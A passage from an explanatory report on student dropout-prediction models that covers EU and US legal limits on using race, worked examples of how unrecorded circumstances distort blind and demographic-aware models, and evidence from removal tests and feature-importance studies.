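The European Commission proposed relaxing the test from strict necessity to plain necessity. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked lawmakers to keep the stricter test (National Law Review, 2026). Lawmakers restored it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

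Article 4a covers finding and correcting bias. It does not permit using ethnicity as a predictor, which would need another exception, such as the student's explicit consent. Weighting errors by group in training looks like correction, so the middle course may well be lawful. The conditions make regular checks awkward. A university that deletes its ethnicity data after one repair must collect them again for the next cohort, and the ban on sharing appears to rule out the trusted third parties that Xin and colleagues recommend. Their findings could help a university meet the first condition, since they show that guesses are a poor substitute for the real data. Article 4a does not itself require a university to check a model it merely uses, though providers of high-risk systems must look for bias from December 2027.

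### Race and federal law in the United States

In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, which includes nearly every public school and college. For decades the government's regulations also covered "disparate impact", which the New Jersey School Boards Association's *U.S. Department of Education Rescinds Title VI Regulations* (2026) describes as the unequal effect of a neutral policy on a particular group, without any intent to discriminate. Under those regulations, a model that did not use race but failed to flag far more at-risk Black students than white ones could have prompted a federal investigation.

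The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025, and the Department of Education (2026) did the same on 24 July 2026. The Department of Education argued that the old rules let demographic data alone prove a violation and so pushed schools into "racial balancing". It did not seek public comment first, K-12 Dive reported, and civil rights advocates objected. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) expect legal challenges. They note that the department's civil rights office will now pursue only intentional discrimination, while state civil rights laws and federal duties to retain data remain in force. Private plaintiffs have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since the Supreme Court's 2001 ruling in *Alexander v. Sandoval*.

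Intentional discrimination is the greater danger for an aware model. If race is a predictor, two students with identical records can get different scores because of their race, and the college may offer tutoring to only one of them. In a February 2025 letter, the Department of Education told schools and colleges to stop using race, or proxies for it, in their operations. The letter relied on the 2023 admissions ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Education Department's DEI Certification Requirement for Schools*. A federal judge struck the letter down in August 2025, and the department dropped its appeal in January 2026, according to the law firm Barclay Damon's *US Department of Education Drops Appeal Against Federal Court Case* (2026). The letter no longer has force, but Higher Ed Dive reported that the department would keep using Title VI against diversity programmes.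 As of December 2026, a college that reserved support for one race, or used race to decide who gets it, would run a clear risk of investigation, even though the courts have not settled how far the admissions ruling reaches.

The July rule does not stop a school from recording race or comparing a model's errors by race, so the use that Baker and colleagues recommend carries the least legal risk. It is less clear how safely a school can act on the comparison. Education Week (2026) quotes Kimberly Richey, the department's assistant secretary for civil rights, objecting that earlier federal guidance on discipline had pushed schools to ease enforcement when one race would be overrepresented in the figures. An official who takes that view might also object to a developer who retrains a model until it flags every race equally often. Correcting a faulty label or adding a missing variable would be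 easier to defend, because neither sets a target by race.

Some colleges are turning to family income and first-generation status, which Title VI does not cover. The EDU Ledger's *When Equity Changes Its Language, Who Gets Left Behind?* (2026) reports advocates' warning that replacing race with such traits makes Black students harder to track and serve. A college that stopped recording race could still check its model by income, but it could not directly check whether the model misses Black students more often than white students.

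## The case that unrecorded circumstances matter more than either choice

On the third view, a demographic attribute often predicts dropout because it stands in for conditions that the institution never recorded. Having parents who never went to college does not in itself make a student leave, but it may make conditions that can more likely, such as long hours of paid work. Neither an aware model, which uses the attribute, nor a blind model, which omits it, has the information that separates one student from the next.

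### Where the view comes from

Yu and colleagues saw that most of the campus students who dropped out had low risk scores, which led them to suspect that universities overlook contextual factors. They proposed re-examining the theory behind the choice of predictors and working closely with practitioners.

*Disproved predictions of at-risk students*, from eSTEeM, the Open University's centre for scholarship and innovation, describes a project that examined confident but wrong predictions about students' first assignment. The explanations the researchers found, partly by interviewing students, had nothing to do with any data in the model. Because the project selected large errors, it does not show how often missing circumstances matter in ordinary predictions.

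Andalibi, Pyle and colleagues (2023) make a similar point from sociology in *Conceptualizing Algorithmic Stigmatization*. They argue that a risk model reduces a student's life to categories such as "low-income" and her learning to grades on a transcript. A count of library visits labels her a high or low user without recording why she goes or stays away. They trace differences in retention to causes such as racialised wealth inequality and underfunded schools, and object that the word "risk" places the problem in the student. Their argument rests on existing literature, so it identifies a mechanism for the harm but does not measure how common it is.

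### What happens when a cause goes unrecorded

Suppose a student's risk of dropping out, *Y*, depends on something the university logs, *X*, and on a circumstance it does not log, *U*:

*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *cU*

Here *c* is the effect of the circumstance among students with the same *X*. Each student belongs to group 0 or group 1. Among students with the same *X*, let the average of *U* be *u* in group 0 and *u* + *d* in group 1. Suppose group 1 makes up the same share *p* of students at every value of *X*, so that *X* does not help predict a student's group.

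The true average risk at a given *X* is *a* + *bX* + *cu* in group 0, and it is higher by *cd* in group 1. A blind model can only give everyone the average of the two, which is *a* + *bX* + *cu* + *pcd*. Subtracting that score from each group's true risk gives the model's average error:

- for group 1, (1 − *p*)*cd*, so the score is too low if *c* and *d* are positive
- for group 0, −*pcd*, so the score is too high

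The two errors cancel when weighted by group size, so the model looks accurate overall. If *X* carried information about group membership, the blind model would recover part of the difference and both errors would shrink.

An aware model gives each group its own average, so the average error in both groups falls to zero. An individual student's error is still *c* times the difference between her own *U* and her group's average, because the attribute doesn't account for any variation within groups.

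Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, prove a more general result for linear regression on variables measured with random error, treating a missing variable as one with unlimited error. Even with infinite data and the same amount of error for everyone, a blind model misjudges two groups by different amounts whenever their averages differ. They also removed variables from three real datasets, including one on the final grades of 649 secondary school pupils. As they removed variables, a gap in the blind model's average error opened between male and female pupils, but not between male and female law students, whose averages were similar. Khani and Liang describe the more fundamental problem as "the lack of information about individuals".

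### A worked example

For example, 1,000 students might have identical logs, with 400 in group 1 and 600 in group 0. Long hours of paid work raise the risk of dropping out from 10% to 30%, but the university does not record working hours. 60% of students in group 1 work long hours, compared with 30% in group 0. So *c* is 20 percentage points, *d* is 0.3 and *p* is 0.4.

| | Students | Dropouts | Blind score | Aware score | Score if hours are known |
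|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, long hours | 240 | 72 | 18.4% | 22% | 30% |
| Group 1, other students | 160 | 16 | 18.4% | 22% | 10% |
| Group 0, long hours | 180 | 54 | 18.4% | 16% | 30% |
| Group 0, other students | 420 | 42 | 18.4% | 16% | 10% |

The blind score is on average 3.6 points too low for group 1 and 2.4 points too high for group 0, as the formulas predict. The aware scores match the group averages, but they are wrong for every student, because each student's true risk is either 10% or 30%. Group membership accounts for only about 9% of the variation in who works long hours.

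At a threshold of 20%, the three models produce these results:

| | Blind model | Aware model | Model with hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged students | 0 | 400 | 420 |
| Flagged students who drop out | 0 | 88 | 126 |
| False alarms | 0 | 312 | 294 |
| Missed students | 184 | 96 | 58 |
| Missed, as share of dropouts in group 1 | 100% | 0% | 18% |
| Missed, as share of dropouts in group 0 | 100% | 100% | 44% |

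The aware model flags all of group 1, including the 160 students who do not work long hours, and misses every student in group 0 who does. The model with hours flags every student who works long hours and no one else. Using it, advisers would make 20 more calls than with the aware model and reach 38 more of the students who are going to leave. This difference depends partly on the threshold, since at 15% both the blind and the aware model would flag all 1,000 students.

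Checking by group could be misleading. The blind model helps nobody, yet it flags the same share of each group, which satisfies demographic parity, and misses the same share of each group's dropouts. The model with hours fails both tests because long hours are more common in group 1. A calibration check would show that the blind model's 18.4% is too low for group 1 and too high for group 0. The aware model passes that check but still misses every working student in group 0. These checks compare averages between groups, but the important difference here is between students in the same group.

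Group membership adds nothing once the model has the hours, as with the downloads in the case of students who never log in. In practice, a university might record only one of several circumstances, and group membership would keep some of its weight as a stand-in for the others.

Demographic stand-ins for missing circumstances also go out of date. Suppose the university offers grants and the share of group 1 working long hours falls to 30%, the same as in group 0. Average risk is now 16% in both groups, but the aware model still gives group 1 a score of 22%, 6 points too high. If the university trained the model on one earlier cohort and then adds new cohorts of equal size to the training data, the error falls to 3 points after one new cohort, 2 after two and 1 after five. Khani and Liang derive the same gradual decline for linear models. The blind model's score of 18.4% is also too high,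 but by the same amount for both groups. The aware model's error supports Baker and colleagues' worry that a fixed attribute can keep a student's score high after her situation has improved.

### Risk of dropping out and need for help

Knowing that a student works long hours also suggests what might help her, perhaps a grant or an evening class, whereas a predicted risk of 30% does not. Training labels usually leave out this kind of information. McConvey and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that the Ontario college's "unsuccessful" category does not show whether a student ran out of money, chose the wrong programme or had relatives to look after.

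Education experts interviewed for *Lost in Translation* (2022) raised the same complaint, which one researcher summed up as "You don't improve things by predicting them better."

Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) express this complaint as a mathematical model in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*. Hidden conditions determine whether a student returns for a second year. A college can pay to measure some of these conditions, and can then act to change one of them for each student. In the simplest case there are two conditions, such as working too much at a job and gaps in calculus, and a student returns only if she has neither.

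If each problem independently affects a quarter of 1,600 students, then 300 are only overworked, 300 only lack calculus, 100 have both problems and 900 have neither. A perfect forecast identifies all 700 students who will leave, but not their reasons. If the college tutors all 700 in calculus, it keeps the 300 who only lack calculus, and the other 400 still leave. If it instead asks students only whether they are overworked, the answers predict dropout less well, because they miss the 300 who only lack calculus. But by giving financial aid to the 400 who say yes, the college keeps 300 students, the same number as before, with 300 fewer interventions.

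Liu and colleagues prove that, when each condition is either good or bad, a perfect forecast of the outcome is always the best single measurement only if one action would rescue everyone who is going to fail. If tutoring alone kept every student, the college would only need to know who would otherwise leave. The proof assumes that the college understands exactly how each condition affects the outcome, which no real college does, and that it chooses in advance what to measure for everyone. In practice, a college could use the forecast to pick out the 700, have an adviser talk to each of them, and keep 600 by matching the help to the problem. That seems the best defence of risk scores against this criticism, but it depends on advisers having time for 700 conversations.

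Some recorded facts already suggest how to help a student. Liu and colleagues give the example of the Pell grant, federal aid for American students with exceptional financial need. A recipient has shown that she needs money and is in good academic standing, so more money is likely to help her. Family income is therefore closer to a circumstance than race or gender is, and the third view's objection to using it is weaker.

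The students at highest risk may also not be the ones an intervention helps most. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment in which the City University of New York sent randomly selected community college students texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. In 2017, among 25,167 students, the reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then estimated the effect of reminding only half of the students. Reminding the half least likely to apply would have produced less than a third of the full gain, while choosing half at random would have produced about half of it. The best rule gave priority to students with a middling chance of applying and would have produced around 75% of the full gain.

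This is probably because a weak nudge works on students who were already close to applying. A grant or a personal tutor might work differently and help the students at highest risk most. The experiment also measured whether students submitted an application form, not whether they dropped out. It does not show that predictions are useless, because the best rule started from each student's predicted chance of applying and then estimated where a reminder would make the most difference.

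Some direct evidence suggests that risk scores can find students who benefit from contact. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) describes a 2020 trial among students with a predicted 31% to 40% chance of completion. Staff made motivational contact with a random selection of them, and significantly more of the contacted students stayed. The result supports using scores to choose whom to contact, although a trial within one band cannot show whether students in another band would have gained more.

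### Whether a university could collect the missing facts

One practical objection to the third view is that these circumstances are hard to record accurately. Paid hours change from week to week, and a student can fall ill in the middle of term. Students' answers also depend on how they expect the university to use them. Students may understate their hours for fear of being labelled "at risk", or overstate them in the hope of getting a grant.

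Partial answers would still help. Suppose a random half of the 1,000 students in the earlier example reported their hours, and the university used the aware score for the rest. It would flag 410 students and reach 107 of the future dropouts, halfway between the results of the aware model and the model with hours. But the students with the longest hours may have the least time for a questionnaire, so those who answered would probably not be a random half.

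The objection about intrusion is harder to answer. Questions about health, debt or care for relatives are very personal. Andalibi and colleagues describe the tracking of flagged students as a form of surveillance, and note that universities sometimes use records of which buildings students enter with their ID cards. A fuller record of a student's life would explain her situation better but also expose more of it, which is a difficult tradeoff for critics who say that risk scores strip away context.

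eSTEeM reports that the Open University will add data on student finance to its model. For other circumstances, the project's researchers proposed either a questionnaire at the start of a module or a conversation with the tutor before it begins. A conversation can inform the tutor without putting the student's answers in a database. A university could go further and advertise a hardship fund to every student. That requires no model, but it would miss students who do not like to ask.

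### What grades may already capture

Another objection is that recording the circumstance may add little to the prediction. Long hours at work can lower a student's marks, which the university already has. Yu and colleagues cite research showing that early course grades are among the best predictors of persistence and graduation, even after accounting for students' backgrounds.

In the derivation, *c* measures the effect of *U* among students with the same *X*. Once *X* includes grades, *c* leaves out any effect that long hours have by lowering grades. Suppose that, among students with the same grades, those who work long hours have a 14% risk of dropping out and the others have 10%. At a threshold of 20%, knowing the hours would not change which students are flagged. The objection is weaker early on, because a model that scores students at enrolment has no college grades to use, and some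 students leave before they get any grades.

The dropouts a model misses do not prove that a hidden cause exists. The models that Yu and colleagues built had first-term grades and still missed almost half of the campus dropouts. But even the model with hours misses 58 of the 184 dropouts in the example, because some students with a risk of 10% do leave. Other causes, such as a death in the family in spring, happen after the autumn scores come out, so no questionnaire could record them in time. To find out how much a circumstance adds, researchers have to put it into a model that already has grades and see how much the predictions improve.

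Knowing a student's circumstances could help an adviser choose the right support even if it did not improve the predictions. Two students may have the same poor midterm mark, one because she works nights and the other because she never learned calculus. An adviser who has only the mark must guess which needs a grant and which needs a tutor.

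## Do demographic attributes drive the predictions?

Researchers who inspect trained student risk models often find that the models rely heavily on demographic attributes, but a model retrained without those attributes usually predicts about as well as before. Both findings can be true of the same model, because a model can rely on attributes that it doesn't need to predict well.

### Feature importance and removal

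Feature importance is a score for how much a trained model relies on a variable. A decision tree repeatedly splits students into smaller groups, each time using the variable and cut-off that best separate the students who fail from those who don't. A variable's score depends on how much its splits improve that separation, and splits that affect more students count more. Software then scales the scores to add up to 100%. For a regression, researchers can put every variable on the same scale and compare the sizes of the weights. Both methods measure a variable's importance relative to the others in the model, so a variable can score high even if the model barely improves on guessing.

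In a removal test, or ablation study, researchers train a model on all the variables and measure its accuracy on students it has not seen. They then delete some variables, retrain the model and measure again. The fall in accuracy shows what the deleted variables contribute that the others cannot replace. Da Silva and colleagues delete whole blocks of variables at once. Deleting variables one at a time can make two that carry the same information each look useless, because the other is still in the model.

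A small invented regression shows how far the tests can diverge. Suppose a model predicts final marks *Y* from early marks *X* and a demographic attribute *A*, all on the same standardised scale, with weights *b* and *a*:

*Y* = *bX* + *aA* + error

If *r* is the correlation between *X* and *A*, the model explains *b*² + *a*² + 2*abr* of the variation in final marks. A model retrained on early marks alone explains (*b* + *ar*)², so removing the attribute reduces the explained variation by *a*²(1 − *r*²).

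Suppose early marks have a weight *b* of 0.5, the attribute has a weight *a* of 0.2, and the correlation *r* between them is 0.6. The attribute's importance is its share of the total weight, 0.2 out of 0.7, or 29%. Removing it lowers the explained variation only from 41% to 38.4%. The loss is small partly because early marks contain some of the same information, so their weight rises to 0.62 when the model is retrained. Removal may affect the accuracy of flags even less, because a flag changes only if the student's score crosses the threshold, and corrected flags can offset new mistakes.

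### The removal test at a large American university

Yu and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of removing demographic attributes, on 93,457 campus students and 24,198 online students. They compared models with and without gender, first-generation status, minority status and high financial need. They used separate models for the two populations and tested them on students who entered in autumn 2018, 14,275 on campus and 6,939 online.

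| | Trees, aware | Trees, blind | Regression, aware | Regression, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus, correct predictions | 83.9% | 83.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Campus, dropouts flagged | 54.1% | 54.1% | 53.2% | 53.3% |
| Online, correct predictions | 75.8% | 75.6% | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| Online, dropouts flagged | 67.3% | 67.1% | 66.7% | 66.8% |

The largest difference in accuracy was 0.2 percentage points, or about 14 of the online students. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the researchers' test was rather insensitive because it treated the aware and blind results as though they came from separate groups of students. By a rough calculation, it would have missed any difference in online accuracy smaller than about 1.2 points. Still, the measured differences are too small to matter much to an adviser.

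Yu and colleagues noted that this seems to conflict with earlier research on how strongly background affects success at college, and they tested two explanations. One was that the attributes do not predict dropout well in the first place. They fitted a regression that used only the four attributes and every combination of them, and calculated a pseudo-R². This measure compares how probable the recorded outcomes are under the model with how probable they would be if every student had the same risk:

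pseudo-R² = 1 − ln *L*(model) / ln *L*(same risk for everyone)

It is 0 if the model adds nothing and 1 if it predicts perfectly. The result was 0.006 for both campus and online students.

The figure can be this low even when there are visible gaps between groups. Among the campus students who entered in 2018, 17.9% of first-generation students left, compared with 13.5% of the others. At those rates, first-generation status alone would have a pseudo-R² of about 0.004. Knowing a student's group changes her estimated risk by a few percentage points, but most students in both groups stay.

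The other explanation was that the remaining 54 variables already reveal the attributes. Yu and colleagues tried to predict each attribute from those variables. They concluded that only gender could plausibly be recovered, with a pseudo-R² of 0.187 on campus and 0.159 online.

The first explanation therefore seems to account for most of the accuracy result. At this university the four attributes contributed little even before grades were added, so the study cannot show how well grades would replace them where the gaps are wider. Yu and colleagues suggest that the attributes might contribute more to fairness where existing inequalities are larger. Their blind model also kept some background information, including age, part-time status and high school grades. The four attributes shifted the risk rankings slightly, but not enough to change the flags measurably.

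### An Australian programme and American high schools

Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues (2023), in *Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?*, tested models on three years of dropout data from one programme at a large Australian university. Including the protected attributes changed the predictions only marginally. They concluded that an attribute makes a difference when it is correlated with the outcome and also has high importance in the model. The four attributes at Yu and colleagues' university are barely correlated with the outcome.

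High schools offer a harder test, because pupils may leave years after the school makes its prediction. *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts*, by Pan and Zhang, used a national American survey of pupils who were in ninth grade in 2009. Of the 17,332 pupils sampled, 2,714 had dropped out at some point. The predictors came from the first semester of ninth grade and included a maths test, pupils' attitudes to maths and science, and how far their parents expected them to go in education. Pan and Zhang trained five kinds of model with and without gender and race.

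They compared the models partly by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen dropout a higher score than a randomly chosen pupil who stayed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In four of the five kinds of model, removing gender and race changed the AUC by no more than 0.006. The neural network, for example, had an AUC of 0.786 with them and 0.787 without them.

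The exception was logistic regression, which did better without the attributes. Its AUC rose from 0.713 to 0.744, and it flagged 60% of the dropouts instead of 49%. In a test group of about 3,470 pupils, it flagged roughly 60 more dropouts and raised about 80 more false alarms. An extra variable should not normally hurt a simple regression this much in a sample this large. The training method may be responsible, since the researchers balanced the data for this model with artificial dropout records that software made by blending real ones.

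Both versions of every model included a measure of socioeconomic status that combined family income, the parents' education and occupations, and the type of area. Pan and Zhang treated it as a legitimate predictor because it is a strong one. Their test therefore shows that gender and race added little to models that already included family circumstances and maths scores. It does not show that the models could have done without background information altogether.

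### Weight without accuracy

Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues, in *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions*, applied both tests to four public datasets. EDM stands for educational data mining. One dataset covers engineering students in Colombia, one covers pupils at two secondary schools in Portugal, and one covers pupils mostly from Kuwait and Jordan. The last is the Open University data without the students who withdrew. An extended version of the study gives these results for boosted trees:

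| | Colombia | Portugal | Kuwait and Jordan | Open University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 12,411 | 1,044 | 480 | 22,437 |
| Measure | Typical error in marks | Typical error in marks | F1 score | F1 score |
| Same prediction for everyone | 23.11 | 3.86 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Demographic attributes only | 20.43 | 3.83 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Study records and activity only | 14.39 | 1.49 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
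| Both | 14.28 | 1.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Importance of the attributes when the model has both | 23% | 26% | 26% | 8% |

A lower error is better, and so is a higher F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. The demographic attributes had some predictive value on their own in the Colombian data and in the data from Kuwait and Jordan. In every dataset, they added almost nothing once the model had study records or activity data, but they still accounted for between 8% and 26% of the importance in the models.

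According to Cohausz and colleagues, demographic attributes add little accuracy because a student's earlier marks and activity are mediators that already reflect much of the effect of having little money or not knowing whom to ask for help.

The Portuguese result needs another explanation, because the attributes hardly predicted marks there even by themselves. They still accounted for a quarter of the importance in the trees, and the error was slightly higher with them than without. One likely reason is chance. The dataset has 17 demographic attributes and only nine variables on performance and activity, so the algorithm has many opportunities to find an attribute that happens to separate a few pupils in the training data. The researchers suggest instead that an attribute may help the model correct a bias in another variable, much as knowing a student's race could help it discount unfair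 recommendation letters.

The weight a model gives to demographic attributes can change its predictions for individual students. For the Open University data, the extended study deleted the attributes and their weights from a finished regression model and recalculated the predictions. A third of the students switched between a predicted pass and a predicted fail. This shows how much the finished model relied on the attributes, but it overstates the effect of leaving them out from the start, because the researchers did not let the other weights adjust. A model retrained without the attributes reached the same F1 score, but equal F1 scores do not guarantee that two models flag the same students.

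### The finding that static variables carry 68% of the importance

Kaushal and Mall (2025), in *AI-Driven Early Warning Systems for Student Success*, used the Open University data and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained a decision tree to predict which registrations would end in failure or withdrawal, and reported that "static demographic features" accounted for 68% of the feature importance. The student's region had 28%, and the number of clicks on the learning platform had only 1%. They concluded that a university could predict risk in the second week, mostly from demographic information, without waiting for assessment results.

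The figure depends on which variables the model had. Kaushal and Mall prepared variables for assessment scores but left them out of the tree so that it could predict before any scores existed. Ten of the tree's eleven variables were fixed when the course began, and the other was clicks. Importance adds up to 100%, so all the importance not assigned to clicks went to the fixed variables.

Kaushal and Mall also counted the module code and the code for the module's particular run as demographic, though both describe the course. The published total of 68% for the demographic category does not match the published list of top scores, where the seven variables from that category add up to 79%. Without the two course codes, the remaining five add up to 60%, and disability, which is not on the list, could raise that to at most 66%.

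The low score for clicks is even harder to reconcile with the paper's other results. Kaushal and Mall trained the tree once, on data from whole courses, and applied it to the data available at six dates between weeks 2 and 20. Only clicks could change between those dates. The reported error rates imply that the tree flagged about 59% of students in week 2 and about 42% in week 20. Clicks must therefore have changed the flags of at least one student in six, which is a lot for a variable with 1% of the importance.

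The case for prediction in week 2 is also weaker than it looks. Kaushal and Mall recommend a neural network for the early weeks because it identified 97% of the students who went on to fail or withdraw. But its other error rates imply that it flagged about 96% of all students, so an adviser could do as well by contacting everyone.

The paper does not test how the tree performs with variables removed, and it does not describe holding back any students from training. In *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, Ma and Zhang (2026) used the same data to predict the same outcome for the same 32,593 registrations, but included assessment scores. Their boosted trees were right 86% of the time, against 77% for Kaushal and Mall's tree. Part of the gap may come from the better algorithm, and scores from a whole course are not available early. But the comparison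 suggests that the fixed variables seemed dominant mainly because Kaushal and Mall's tree lacked assessment scores, the strongest predictor.

A high score from demographic attributes alone can mislead in the same way. Cohausz and colleagues describe an earlier study that reported high F1 scores using only the demographic attributes in the Open University data, but did not compare them with a simple baseline. In their own tests on that data, a model that used only these attributes scored 0.81, the same as predicting that every student would pass.

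### Weight in commercial systems

Baker and colleagues noted that commercial models in American schools also rely heavily on single attributes, with one attribute sometimes accounting for more than a quarter of the predictive power. The Markup's *This Private Equity Firm Is Amassing Companies That Collect Data* (2022) describes one such system in the school district of Elgin, Illinois. District documents show that gender and eligibility for free or cheaper school lunches, a stand-in for family income, ranked among the most important factors in PowerSchool's estimate of whether a pupil would graduate on time. The models also used attendance, discipline and test scores.

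Race was once a heavily weighted variable too. PowerSchool told The Markup that developers removed it in 2017, before PowerSchool bought the company that made the models. The account includes no accuracy figures from before and after the change, so it does not show whether race had improved the predictions.

The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops Race from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reported that several universities used race as a "high impact predictor" in software from the company EAB. In *Selling Student Success*, Vasquez, Gándara and colleagues (2026) note that EAB's models differ between institutions and often include age, gender, race and first-generation status. They cite an estimate that about a third of American four-year institutions had bought predictive analytics by 2019, and add that the products are often proprietary and so hard for outsiders to evaluate.

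These reports show that the models relied on the attributes. Based on evidence from public datasets, many of the models might have predicted as well without them, but a school cannot know this about its own product unless it or the company runs a removal test. If accuracy holds without an attribute, the school can drop it with little loss, and people who want to keep it need a reason other than better predictions.

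### How early the model predicts

Many of the variables that replace demographic attributes do not exist when a student arrives. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* finds that failed courses, grade trends and credits earned are among the most consistent predictors of dropout.

*Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) lists much the same academic events that sociologists of dropout had already identified, and nearly all of these events take at least a term to appear.

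Several earlier studies that Cohausz and colleagues review fit this pattern. For example, Sweeney and colleagues predicted students' grades term by term and found that demographic data mattered more at the beginning, when there were few past grades. The simulated admissions office in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* also had only high school data, and race clearly improved its ranking.

Elgin's experience supports the same conclusion. PowerSchool's models scored pupils from first grade, but the district showed staff the graduation scores only from seventh grade. Its assessment coordinator told The Markup that the models for the lower grades were less accurate and relied "a lot more heavily on demographic-type data".

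In *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues criticise fairness research for paying little attention to timing. Yu and colleagues used data from the end of the first term, but a third of the American universities in one survey said they acted on warnings within the first six weeks, so the finding that the attributes add nothing may not apply to them. Yanagiura and colleagues built a model for 2,457 students at a private Japanese university from data that many colleges hold at enrolment. It could not use race, family income or first-generation status, because Japanese universities rarely record them. The attributes that can drive a prediction therefore depend partly on what a country's institutions collect.

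Race and gender do not always improve early predictions. Pan and Zhang's models predicted dropout from the first semester of ninth grade and performed almost as well without them, probably because the maths test and family circumstances provided the same information. But demographic attributes can appear in the best model even when it has early marks, as in *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?*, which compared combinations of variables for one computing course.

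The best model in *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026) reached an AUC of 0.74 using early marks, platform activity, gender, sponsorship and whether the student belonged to a COVID-19 cohort. The sample was small, and cohort membership describes the year more than the student. Because the comparisons above are mostly between different institutions, a better test would compare models with and without demographic attributes for the same students at enrolment, after six weeks and at the end of term.

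### The modeller's choices

Removal tests usually cover one model, although its developers could reasonably have built it in many other ways. In *Understanding Predictive Models of Student Success with a Multiverse Analysis*, Tang, Harvey and colleagues built 6,912 versions of a model that predicts whether first-year students at an American public university will re-enrol. They covered every combination of eleven choices, including the algorithm, the treatment of missing values and whether to use race. The team included Yu and Kizilcec, who had also worked on the 2021 study.

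The AUC scores of versions with and without race largely overlapped. Deleting records to balance the data made a far bigger difference. About 98% of the students re-enrolled, and some versions removed most of those students before training. These versions typically had AUCs 0.2 to 0.25 lower than the others because they had so few records left to learn from.

Tang and colleagues ranked the 3,456 model versions with race and the 3,456 without it by AUC, and the two curves overlapped. The two sets therefore perform similarly overall, but race could still help some versions and harm others by similar amounts. Comparing each version with and without race would give stronger evidence. All the versions also used students' college grades, so the study does not cover prediction at enrolment.

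Importance scores also depend on the modeller's choices and, on small datasets, on chance. Ma and Zhang randomly split each of three datasets into training and test students 100 times and recalculated the scores each time. On the Open University data, the scores of the ten most important variables had standard deviations below 12% of their averages. On a dataset of 145 university students, the standard deviations were between 18% and 41%, so the order of the variables could change considerably from one split to the next.

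Different algorithms can also give different importance to the same variables in the same data. Ma and Zhang compared the variable rankings from a regression with those from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. For the ten leading variables in the Open University data, the rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 means identical order. On the two smaller datasets it was about 0.5. The extended study by Cohausz and colleagues found a similar difference in the Portuguese data, where demographic attributes accounted for 8% of the importance in a regression and 26% in boosted trees.

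Because the Open University scores are steady, chance is unlikely to explain Kaushal and Mall's 68%. Another random selection of students would probably have given a similar figure, but adding the assessment scores would probably have changed it.

Removal tests have a related weakness, because they usually measure accuracy on students from the institutions that supplied the training data. Ma and Zhang trained models on one of the two Portuguese schools and tested them on the other, without the pupils' earlier marks in the subject. The regression explained 24% of the variation in final marks when the test pupils came from both schools. On a school left out of its training data, it did worse than predicting the average mark for everyone. A school that buys a model trained elsewhere therefore cannot rely on the developer's removal test and would have to repeat it on its own past students.

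## Why a model without demographic attributes can still be unfair

At the university Yu and colleagues studied, a model without demographic attributes predicted as well as one with them, mainly because the attributes were weak predictors of the outcome. When the two models perform equally well because other variables already contain the same information, the model without the attributes will still flag some groups more often than others.

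Fairness through unawareness is therefore a narrow guarantee, since two groups whose recorded variables differ can still be flagged at very different rates. Conditional demographic parity, a looser version of demographic parity, requires equal flag rates only among students who match on a chosen set of legitimate variables. A blind model meets this requirement automatically if every variable it uses counts as legitimate. If a college decides that postcode is not legitimate, the same model can fail, because students with equal grades may get different scores depending on where they live.

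### How an attribute can be connected to the outcome

In *Investigating demographic features and their connection to performance, predictions, and fairness*, their extended study of four public datasets, Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues (2024) work out what removing a demographic attribute does under different causal patterns. Below, *A* is the attribute, *X* is a recorded variable, *Y* is the outcome, and an arrow means "causes".

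**Direct effect (*A* → *Y*).** Suppose a college moves a course to a building without a lift, and students who use wheelchairs leave even though their marks and attendance were like everyone else's. A model could have identified them only from the disability column. Without that column, the model is less accurate and flags wheelchair users and other students equally often. Cohausz and colleagues think such a loss of accuracy can be desirable. In their example, an admissions committee underrates women, so an accurate model would copy its prejudice. In the lift example, though, the less accurate model misses students the college needed to contact, so equal flag rates are no improvement.

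**Mediator (*A* → *X* → *Y*).** Pupils from poor families may have nowhere quiet to work, hand in fewer assignments and fail for that reason. If a model has the assignment record, removing the poverty column reduces accuracy little or not at all, and poor pupils still get more flags. If poverty also affects failure directly, removing the column reduces accuracy somewhat and narrows the gap in flags.

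**Proxy (*X* ← *A* → *Y*).** Family income (*A*) affects both where a student lives (*X*) and whether she can afford to stay enrolled (*Y*). If the postcode has no effect of its own on dropout, it is a proxy for income. When the income column is removed, the model relies on the postcode instead, so accuracy drops slightly and much of the gap between income groups remains. Cohausz and colleagues advise removing known proxies along with the attribute.

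**Distorted measure (*A* → *X* ← *C* → *Y*).** A hidden cause *C* affects both the outcome *Y* and a recorded variable *X*, and the attribute *A* distorts only *X*. Suppose that knowledge of maths determines pupils' final marks, and that a placement test in English understates the knowledge of pupils who speak another language at home. Let the two language groups be equally large and know equally much on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and let the test score one group exactly right and the other 10 points too low. A regression that includes the language group adds the 10 points back and predicts every mark correctly. Removing the language group makes the model less accurate, because it then explains only 80% of the variation in marks, and less fair, because its predictions for the second group are 8 points lower on average although the two groups do equally well.

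| Pattern | School example | Accuracy after removal | Group gap in predictions after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Disability and a building without a lift | Falls | Disappears |
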